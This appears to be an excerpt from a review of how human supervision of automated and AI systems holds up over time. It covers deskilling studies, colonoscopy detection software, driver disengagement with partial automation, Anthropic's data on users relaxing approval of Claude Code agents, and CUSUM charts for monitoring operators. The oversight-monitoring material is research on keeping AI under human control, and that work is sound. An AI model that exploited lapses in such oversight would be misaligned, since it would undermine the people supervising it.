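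Meeting failures in person may work better than hearing about them. A simple model of belief explains why. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use one in which a person starts with an estimate p of how often the AI is right and holds it as firmly as if it rested on S earlier cases. After seeing c further successes and f failures, the person's estimate should be

(S · p + c) / (S + c + f)

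If p is 80% and S is 10, one success raises the estimate to 81.8%, while one failure lowers it to 72.7%. Someone who already trusts a system learns much more from watching it fail than from watching it succeed again.

Real people often don't revise their estimates of an AI's accuracy at all. In an experiment that was later reanalysed, 240 participants each received 30 AI answers and learned after each one whether it was right. In 67.3% of cases, the participant's stated estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed exactly the same. It was more likely to change when the result was further from what the participant expected. Participants may have rounded their answers or made small revisions that they did not report. Even so, we cannot assume that operators who see mostly correct outputs are learning from each one.

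Many studies train people in the opposite way. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues showed their readers five correct findings to build trust. Their results therefore describe people who were introduced to the system only through its successes. Staff may behave similarly when a hospital introduces software with a sales demonstration.

In a 2008 experiment, participants used a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered rare failures of the aid during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly than those who encountered none. There is less reason to expect such training to make people better at recognising an error once they check, because that also depends on knowing the field. For example, a radiologist may look closely at a faint shadow and still be unable to tell what it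 is.

The failures in training also need to resemble those that the operator will meet. Someone who has practised on false alarms may be no better prepared for misses, and an update to the AI system can make the training out of date. No one has established how long operators keep up the extra checking once they return to a system that is nearly always right.

Another option is to change the order of work. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a proposal that radiologists read the image unaided and write down their impression before seeing the AI's finding, then later discuss the cases where the two disagreed. The written impression would also help with measurement, because it would show when the AI had changed the reader's mind. Once the true diagnosis was known, a hospital could then count both the AI errors the reader caught and the correct AI outputs the reader overrode.

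In the aneurysm experiment, where readers had to look at the AI's markings first, the average reading took 136 seconds instead of 179. Much of that time saving would disappear if every reader had to examine the scan alone beforehand.

### Skill after the AI is gone

Other experiments take the AI away and test what people can do without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three of these, with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and about half of them, chosen at random, had a chatbot that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Those who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

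Part of that gap may be an artefact. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with a chatbot could pass this test by copying. They kept 97% of the AI group and only 74% of the control group, so more weak participants remained in the AI group.

The second experiment fixed this with a short test before anyone had assistance, and excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap was much smaller, at 71% against 77%, but still statistically significant. The difference in skipped problems, 10% against 7%, was not statistically significant. A loss of six percentage points after about ten minutes is still notable, if it is real and outlasts the experiment. The third experiment extended the work to reading comprehension.

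Participants' later scores varied with how they had chosen to use the chatbot. Those who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. Those who reported not using the chatbot solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%. Access to a chatbot they didn't use is very unlikely to have made them better at fractions. More likely, people who were already good at fractions saw less need to ask, even though the easy first test had shown little difference between them and the others. The same kind of selection could explain some or all of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

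Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to deal with self-selection by varying how many points participants lost for requesting help. The 124 participants worked on puzzles in which they had to put six objects in the right order by following a set of logical rules. They worked alone for eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and one group lost 0.1 points per request while another lost 0.18. A third group could not get help.

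All three groups got faster with practice. Between the first and last phases, the group without help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66 and the group with cheap help by 1.32. This order is consistent with help interfering with learning, but the difference between 1.95 and 1.32 could easily be due to chance. Accuracy in the final phase was about the same in all three groups. The clearest difference between the randomly assigned groups was in speed. At the end, people who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who had had none.

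The comparison between people who asked for help and people who did not is less informative. Those who asked placed 3.42 objects per minute in the final phase, and those who did not placed 3.86. But 33 of the 75 people who never asked had the option and turned it down, and they may have been better at puzzles or more motivated to solve them. Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of their time reasoning alone gained more skill, and that the number of requests made no difference once their model accounted for this. This fits the idea that help does harm only where it replaces thinking, but participants also chose how long to think, so ability or motivation could explain this result too.

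The researchers used each person's results from the middle phase to predict their results in the final phase. The predictions were too high by 0.22 objects per minute for people who had used help and too low by 0.15 for the others. Even without a causal explanation, this finding is useful because it shows that good results with an AI are a biased predictor of how well someone works alone. It supports Sánchez's advice to measure performance both with and without the AI.

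These experiments do not show deskilling in the strict sense, because the participants were still learning and those with help had less practice than those without. They may have failed to gain a skill rather than lost one. Experienced professionals already have skills to lose. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reported on research by Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, which indicated that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the thinking skills they need when something unexpected happens. For AI, the main evidence on established skills comes from routine work, including records of doctors' colonoscopies.

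### From hours of practice to years of work

Even the longer experiments on bad advice cover only a few days' worth of cases, and their AI systems are wrong far more often than most organisations would accept.

| Experiment | Cases per person with the AI | Share of cases in which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 100 | 12% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 50 | 24% |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 | 50% |
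| Eye-tracking, reported by AuntMinnie | 60 | 47% |
| Jain and colleagues, third wave | about 28 | 12% |

In the earlier example of an operator who slowly becomes complacent, the failure rate began to rise only after about case 175. None of these experiments would have detected that rise. They could also miss a slow improvement, such as a radiologist's growing knowledge of where a particular product tends to fail.

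The radiology experiments also compare readers by their years in the profession rather than their years of using AI. The very experienced readers had seen many more scans than the juniors, but might have had no more practice with the software. An older reader may resist the AI's advice because of better judgment or because of a general reluctance to trust computers. The next generation of senior radiologists will have used AI since their training, so the results for today's seniors may not apply to them.

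In principle, researchers could run a longer experiment that randomly assigns operators to work with or without AI for a year and tests both groups every few months, with the AI and without it. This would be difficult because the tests would need many AI errors. By the sample-size formula for comparing two rates, detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of AI errors that operators catch takes about 385 AI errors in each group. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, each group would need at least 7,700 cases.

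With an AI that is wrong 30% of the time, about 1,280 cases would be enough, which may be why so many experimenters make their AI so unreliable. But errors that frequent constantly remind people to check, whereas someone whose AI is wrong in one case out of twenty may work most of a day without a reminder.

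## Observations of AI tools in daily use

Researchers can use records of daily work to follow people for months or years, with AI tools that are wrong only as often as real products are. But they no longer know how many errors people miss, like the growths a doctor overlooks in a patient's bowel or the faults a programmer lets through. Most studies therefore count something easier to see, such as growths found, hands on a steering wheel or sessions that seem to have ended well. People also choose how much to use a tool and whether to keep using it, and the results of those choices can look like an effect of experience.

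### What the adenoma detection rate measures

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software marks possible growths on the live video, and the doctor decides whether each one is real. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A laboratory examines the tissue, so doctors can't raise their rates by calling every growth an adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer later.

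The rate measures success at finding growths, and it depends on the patients as well as the doctor. If A is the share of patients who have an adenoma and s is the chance that the doctor finds at least one in such a patient, then

adenoma detection rate = A · s

Suppose that 40% of patients have an adenoma and the doctor finds one in 71% of them. The detection rate is then 28.4%. It would drop to 22.4% if the doctor's chance of finding one fell to 56%, or if that chance stayed at 71% but only 31.5% of patients had adenomas. Ordinary records contain the detection rate, but not the share of patients who have adenomas or the doctor's chance of finding one.

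### A fall in four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, saw the rate fall by exactly this much. Four clinics in Poland had joined a trial of detection software, and from late 2021 their equipment automatically switched the software on for some dates and off for others. The researchers looked only at procedures done without AI, and compared those from roughly the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

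The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

On days with AI, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This is also below the original 28.4%, although the difference is not statistically significant after adjustment. The doctors may have lost so much skill or attention that the software only partly made up for it. But a change in patients or working conditions could also have lowered the rate both with and without AI.

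The workload and the patient mix both changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload alone might have led tired or hurried doctors to find fewer adenomas. The later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered the detection rate because adenomas are much more common after 60. But more of them were men, which should have raised it.

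Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. Zhou also thinks that differences between the patients probably remain after the adjustment. Sánchez lists the season as another possible explanation.

Much of the fall came from the study's five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors' rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. If the five women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate after the software arrived would have been about 26.4%. Rates also fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result is partly luck and a more ordinary one follows.

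Doctors still found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 colonoscopies. But these adenomas are so rare that the data are also consistent with a drop of nearly half in the number found.

Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the size and consistency of the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". But when they answered several letters about the study a few months later, they called the work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect was real.

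In one of those letters, which has the same title as the study (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors with a reliable tool get less practice at spotting growths and turn their attention to other parts of the job, such as bringing the whole bowel wall into view. In their view, this change becomes dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Like Sánchez, they recommend measuring performance both with and without AI. They also recommend that doctors regularly work with the software off.

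Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully may need only a reminder on days without AI, but one who can no longer recognise a flat growth needs retraining.

### Two studies that found no lasting decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre from 2021 to 2023. Half of the centre's examination rooms had detection software, so the doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers matched patients in the two kinds of room by their recorded characteristics, and compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 without. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

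The researchers tracked detection with CUSUM charts and grouped the doctors by their detection rates before the software was introduced. In procedures without AI, doctors who had started at 25% or more improved over the three years, while the others showed no significant change. Regression to the mean cannot explain the first group's improvement, because it would have lowered their rates.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the software. The study also lacks a group of doctors who never used AI. A doctor who gained three percentage points in three years with the software would therefore appear to have improved, even if they would have gained six without it.

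Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, drew a more worrying conclusion from the same study, suggesting that the software might distract doctors with tiny growths at the expense of serious ones. The doctors had found more of the dangerous growths in procedures without AI, including invasive cancer at more than twice the rate.

Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small. The reply puts invasive cancers at 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it, and high-grade adenomas, whose cells look most like cancer, at 4.6% and 3.0%. But it also gives counts of 31 and 16 for cancers, and 79 and 72 for high-grade adenomas. Dividing these by the 2,356 colonoscopies in each group gives 1.3% and 0.7% for cancers, and 3.4% and 3.1% for high-grade adenomas.

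The published percentages make more sense as shares of all the growths doctors found. If so, the AI group's percentages are lower partly because doctors using the software also found more harmless growths. The gap in high-grade adenomas then nearly disappears, but the gap in cancers remains.

The reply adds that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for the software to make much difference, so the patients in the two groups probably differed from the start. This is plausible, but it weakens the study's other comparisons too. If matching failed to balance the patients' risk of cancer, it may also have failed to balance their risk of adenomas.

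*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in Norway, who each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The team measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) of at least 5 mm. The doctors judged the size themselves, so this measure is easier to inflate than the adenoma detection rate.

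| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after they stopped using it than before they started. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise. A drop as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely, but a smaller loss is quite possible.

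The experienced doctors may also not have come to depend on the software. It had not raised their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have disliked it. People who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, because the last phase began long after the first. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

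### The rollout at US veterans' hospitals

The largest study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), used more than 334,000 colonoscopies to compare 42 hospitals that received detection software with 97 that did not. The US Veterans Health Administration picked hospitals at random to receive the software between October 2022 and February 2023, which avoided the problem of keen doctors choosing the new tool.

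The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the hospitals with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a difference of 4.9 percentage points between the two changes. The adjusted odds of finding an adenoma rose by 22% (95% interval 15% to 28%).

According to *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* in GI & Hepatology News, the tool's benefit did not vary with doctors' years of experience. Even doctors who started with detection rates above 65% improved, though Dominitz had expected weaker doctors to gain more. As in the radiology experiments, experience here means years in the profession, not years with the software.

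Other studies differ on who benefits. The Norwegian software helped only the inexperienced. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, reported that detection rose significantly among experts, from 47.3% to 59.9%, but not among doctors with 1,000 or fewer colonoscopies. Small studies easily produce such reversals, because a real benefit may not reach statistical significance in the group with fewer patients. The veterans' study is far larger, so its finding of similar benefits across experience levels deserves more weight.

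### How the colonoscopy findings can coexist

The veterans' study measures the doctor and the software together, while the Polish result concerns doctors working without the software, so both findings could apply to the same doctor.

The veterans' figures are also consistent with a fall as large as the Polish one in procedures done without AI. The researchers did not know which procedures used the software, but about three quarters of the 124 doctors who answered a survey said they used it in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies. Suppose that doctors used it in 85% of all procedures and that their rate in the other 15% dropped by six percentage points. The hospital's overall rate would fall by only 0.9 points, which a gain in the procedures with AI could easily outweigh. Dominitz and colleagues describe the question of deskilling as undetermined.

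The veterans' study does help address another concern of Budzyń and colleagues, who suspected that earlier randomised trials had exaggerated the benefit of AI. Doctors doing procedures without AI in those trials were also using it on other patients, and might have become worse without it. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 such trials, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. In the veterans' study, the comparison doctors worked at hospitals without the software, so dependence on it is unlikely to have lowered their detection rate. The rate at hospitals with AI still rose by almost five percentage points relative to theirs.

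Timing may explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, and might have been waiting for the software's markings on days when there were none. The Norwegian doctors did their final colonoscopies after the software had been permanently removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors know they are working without the software. No study has tested this directly, and the Polish clinics were also busier, which would explain the difference equally well.

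Whether the loss is temporary or lasting is important to an organisation. A habit of waiting for the software would matter most where the software is available only on some days or sometimes breaks down. Annual tests might miss this habit if doctors prepare for them by searching carefully again.

None of these studies counts the cancers that doctors failed to prevent. Interval cancers, which appear after a colonoscopy that did not find them and before the next one is due, are a better measure of failure. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes an analysis of records from dozens of American health systems. In that analysis, patients who had AI-assisted colonoscopies developed interval cancers at nearly half the rate seen under earlier practice.

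That is the most encouraging result about actual failures, but it compares patients from different periods. Recent patients have usually had less time to develop a cancer, so the comparison is fair only if the researchers followed both groups for the same length of time. Hospitals that bought the software may also have improved in other ways. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that detection software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

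The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy the software for all its hospitals. This may well be good for patients, but it removes the comparison group that would have been most useful for studying how the software affects doctors over five or ten years.

### Drivers who get used to partial automation

Partly automated cars keep to their lane and control their speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. This resembles Bainbridge's monitoring problem, except that researchers can film the operator. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) filmed volunteers who each drove a car for four weeks.

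Ten drivers had a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which combines automatic speed control and steering. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally reported that drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. IIHS then discovered errors in how staff had classified the video. The corrected data showed that drivers were more than three times as likely to be disengaged, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. News reports and later articles may still repeat the original figure.

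*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) defines disengagement as handling electronics, such as a phone, or taking both hands off the wheel. Its estimates concern odds rather than probabilities, so if drivers were disengaged 10% of the time at first, tripling the odds would raise that to 25%, not 30%.

Some of the change might have come from drivers forgetting about the cameras, but that should have affected their manual driving too, and the gap between manual driving and Pilot Assist grew during the month. When drivers used only automatic speed control and still had to steer, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually, so no longer having to steer seems to have mattered more than having some automation.

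Drivers' attention doesn't always take a month to decline. In a larger analysis, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) studied 29 people in three groups. Two groups became more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month. The remaining nine people were highly distracted from the beginning, doing something other than driving for more than 30% of the time they used it.

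These nine had a newer version of the software with improved steering and attention reminders. The researchers had also switched to recruiting people who did a lot of motorway driving, where the system works best. The drivers, the roads or the update could therefore explain the immediate distraction. A new knee implant or AI model presents the same difficulty, because people and product change together.

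### Drivers who learned the warning system

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) also describes 14 people who had never used partial automation and drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car monitored attention by detecting slight force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a reminder, then gave louder and more urgent alerts, and eventually slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

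The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with the automation on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how quickly they needed to respond, and usually nudged the wheel within about three seconds.

As the month went on, the drivers looked away, took their hands off the wheel and did other things more often around the time of each reminder. Because they had also become better at satisfying the sensor, the escalations alone would make them seem more attentive. A person who must click through every screen before approving an AI's output could learn just as quickly to meet that requirement without paying more attention.

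Only 72 warnings escalated in the whole month, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 that ended in a lockout, so a change in one person's behaviour could have had a large effect on the percentages. About half of all warnings went to drivers who had a hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough, so the number of warnings alone is a poor measure of inattention.

Both car studies measure behaviour rather than failures. Researchers judged drivers' behaviour from recordings and the car's signals, and compared the same people over time, so careful drivers dropping out can't explain the change. But drivers decide when to switch the automation on. If they learned to use it mainly on quiet, straight roads, their later inattention was less dangerous than the same inattention would have been in the first week. IIHS says the safety effect is hard to measure. Four weeks is also too short to show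 whether drivers' behaviour eventually stabilises, or whether they become careful again after a frightening moment.

### Users who approve less and interrupt more

Software companies can observe far more people than any car study can. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, analysed how people use Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands in a programming project. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it act without asking.

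Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

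Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with beginners approving each step in advance and experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. In the formula for the miss rate, the share of actions that users check beforehand falls, but users may partly compensate by watching the work in progress. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures less favourably, stressing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Interruptions rise by only four per 100 turns, but this nearly doubles the rate.

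Neither reading shows how many errors users catch, because nobody counted Claude's errors. Suppose beginners give Claude easy tasks and it goes wrong in 10% of turns, while experienced users give it harder tasks and it goes wrong in 18%. If both groups interrupt half of those turns, the interruption rate will rise from 5% to 9% with experience, although users catch the same share of errors. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks might explain part of the increase.

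Users often interrupt Claude for reasons other than to correct it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases, they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Claude assigned these reasons by reading the sessions. Counting interruptions also misses some of what beginners do, because users can't interrupt an action they refused before it began.

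The rise in automatic approval may partly reflect the product's default settings. Everyone starts with manual approval, and some users may have wanted automatic approval all along but taken time to find the setting.

Self-selection could produce the rise in automatic approval even if no user's behavior changed. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged nearly five a day. Suppose that four fifths of new users are casual and consistently use automatic approval in 15% of their sessions, while one fifth are enthusiasts who consistently use it in 40%. The average for new users is 20%. If only the enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, the average at that point is 40%.

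Some real change is still likely, because people often relax their checks on a tool that works well. To measure it, Anthropic would need to follow the same accounts from their first session to their 750th and report how much each one changed.

Figures from Anthropic's staff show why the comparison has to account for the model's version. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The staff had gained experience, but they had also received better models. Fewer interventions could therefore mean that less went wrong, that people checked less, or both.

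The findings may not apply to other kinds of work. A programmer can let an agent finish and then test the result. As Anthropic points out, people may be slower to stop approving each step in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

### Success among long-standing users

In its March Economic Index report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) examined success rather than supervision. It sampled conversations from one week in February and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, using Claude to judge whether each conversation had succeeded.

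Long-standing users' conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed than newer users' conversations. The long-standing users might have brought easier tasks, so Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and the difference shrank to about three points. When Anthropic also accounted for the model, the country and the type of use, the difference was about four points.

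This result is consistent with people learning to write better requests, but the study measures time since sign-up rather than practice. Someone who opened an account a year ago and used it twice counts as a long-standing user, while someone who has used it all day for five months does not. The study also compares users at a single point in time, so it cannot show that anyone improved.

Survivorship bias is probably the biggest problem. People who got poor results in their first month may have left, and because the sample contains only those who stayed, the average success rate would rise even if nobody had learned anything. Early adopters may also have been more technically skilled from the start. Anthropic discusses both explanations and expects to separate them better as it collects more data.

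For safety, the choice of who judges success matters as much as the sample. Claude, the judge here, can see whether a user seemed satisfied, but a user who has overlooked a serious error may also seem satisfied, so a missed error can count as a success. If experienced users became more trusting and complained less, their measured success might rise while they caught a smaller share of errors. There is no evidence that this happened, but the measure could not distinguish it from real improvement.

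### Expertise in the task

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examines a different variable, expertise, which it defines as knowledge of the particular task, regardless of the person's job or experience with AI. An accountant who has never programmed in Python can be an expert at specifying a script that reconciles accounts, while a senior programmer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language is a beginner.

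The researchers analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated the user's expertise from the transcript and judged whether the session had succeeded. A stricter measure, which Anthropic calls verified success, also required firm evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests or saved changes that matched the task.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
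|---|---|---|
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |

These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value, month and broad type of occupation. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users, with experts doing only slightly better than intermediates. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' still reached verified success. Working in software mattered much less than understanding the task. People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions, and everyone else did in 26%.

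This fits the earlier point that knowledge of the field helps an operator recognise a wrong output. But the method may account for part of the link between expertise and success. Claude rated expertise by how precisely people gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A person may therefore look more expert because their session went smoothly. Someone who asks for tests is also more likely to leave the evidence needed to count a success as verified.

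The choice of task can also introduce selection bias. Experts may recognise which jobs an agent can handle and do the rest themselves, while novices can't tell the difference. Comparing sessions of the same general kind removes only some of this bias.

Experts also gave the agent more to do at a time. One instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts therefore have more work to check after each instruction, so even an expert who detects a larger share of errors could miss more of them in total than a novice.

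The 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, which is far too few to plot an individual's learning curve. Anthropic also could not observe what happened to the code afterwards, so a program that passed its tests and failed a month later would still count as a verified success.

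## Charts that monitor an operator case by case

A supervisor responsible for one operator needs to know when that person starts to fail more often. Comparing failure rates once a year is simple but can be very slow to reveal a change. Suppose an operator handles 1,000 cases a year with an acceptable failure rate of 5%, and the rate doubles to 10% after case 800. The operator finishes the year with about 60 failures instead of 50. An operator whose rate stayed at 5% would have at least 60 failures in about one year out of 12, so the supervisor will probably not act. By the next review, the operator has handled 1,200 cases at the higher rate, with about 60 more failures than expected at 5%.

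Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, add that the length of the review period is arbitrary. A yearly total can also hide a period of poor results if better results offset it. Cordier, Prieur and Duclos, in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, followed a digestive surgeon in Lyon through 145 operations in 14 months. Overall, the surgeon had 2.5 fewer serious complications than expected from the patients' risks, but a chart updated after every operation signalled two periods of deterioration, at operations 52 and 90, and three of improvement.

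The harm from detecting problems late first drew attention in children's heart surgery. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* (1998) cites an analysis of a series of operations in which too many newborns died. The analysis concluded that a cumulative chart would have revealed the high death rate earlier.

### Building the chart

A CUSUM chart keeps a running total of the evidence that an operator has become worse. After case t the total is

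S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + W_t)

where W_t is the score for that case. The chart starts at zero and signals when the total exceeds a limit, h. To set the scores, the supervisor chooses an acceptable failure rate, p₀, and an unacceptable one, p₁. A failure scores ln(p₁/p₀) and a success scores ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)], where ln is the natural logarithm.

If p₀ is 5% and p₁ is 10%, a failure adds ln 2, or 0.693, because failures are twice as likely at the higher rate. A success subtracts only 0.054, because successes are nearly as common at a 10% failure rate as at 5%, so about 13 successes are needed to cancel one failure.

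Here is a short run with h set at 3.

| Cases | Outcome | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3 successes | none (already at zero) | 0 |
| 4 | failure | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 5–9 | 5 successes | −0.270 | 0.423 |
| 10 | failure | +0.693 | 1.116 |
| 11–14 | 4 successes | −0.216 | 0.900 |
| 15 | failure | +0.693 | 1.593 |
| 16 | success | −0.054 | 1.539 |
| 17 | failure | +0.693 | 2.232 |
| 18–21 | 4 successes | −0.216 | 2.016 |
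| 22 | failure | +0.693 | 2.709 |
| 23–24 | 2 successes | −0.108 | 2.601 |
| 25 | failure | +0.693 | 3.294 (signal) |

The chart signals at case 25, after six failures. With h at 2, it would have signalled at case 17, after four failures. After a signal, someone normally looks for the cause and restarts the chart at zero.

The floor at zero stops an operator from building up credit. Without it, the total would drift down by about 17 points over 1,000 cases at the acceptable rate. If the failure rate then doubled, the total would need about 800 more cases to return to zero.

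A popular alternative, which plots the running total of expected deaths minus observed deaths, has this weakness. Steiner and Woodall compared it with the CUSUM chart in a simulation where patients normally had a 10% risk of death but six in a row died just before patient 100. At patient 100, all the CUSUM charts were above their limit, compared with 32% of the expected-minus-observed charts.

CUSUM charts are much worse at detecting small changes. In another simulation, the death rate rose from 10% to 12.5% after patient 100. By patient 200, only 12% of the CUSUM charts were above the limit. Tuning the chart to detect exactly that increase raised the share to only 15%.

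### False alarms and delay

Any CUSUM chart will eventually signal even if the operator's performance never changes, because a series of bad outcomes will occur by chance. Statisticians therefore describe a chart by its average run length, the average number of cases before it signals. A good chart has a long average run length when the operator performs acceptably and a short one otherwise. The approximate figures below are for the chart with rates of 5% and 10%.

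| Limit h | Cases between false alarms, at a 5% failure rate | Cases until a signal, at a 10% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 370 | 65 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 110 |
| 4 | 3,800 | 155 |
| 5 | 11,000 | 205 |

Each step up in h roughly triples the time between false alarms but adds only about 50 cases to the delay. In the opening example, a chart with h set to 3 would signal about 110 cases after the change, by which point the team would have had five or six extra failures instead of 60.

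These figures are averages for a single chart, and individual runs vary widely. An organisation that charts 50 operators, each handling 1,000 cases a year, would have about 40 false alarms a year with h at 3 and about five with h at 5. The right limit depends on what happens after a signal. Forty false alarms may be tolerable if a colleague just looks through the recent cases, but they would be disastrous if each one led to a suspension.

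Twijnstra (2013), in *Laparoscopic hysterectomy*, a Dutch thesis on keyhole removal of the womb, chose fast detection over fewer false alarms. The charts usually detect a doubling of the odds of a poor result within 20 operations, but they also flag an average surgeon about once every 70 to 75 operations. Twijnstra considers this false alarm rate acceptable if the follow-up is quick, and suggests a checklist covering the patient, the surgeon, the team, the equipment and the schedule, though nobody had yet validated it.

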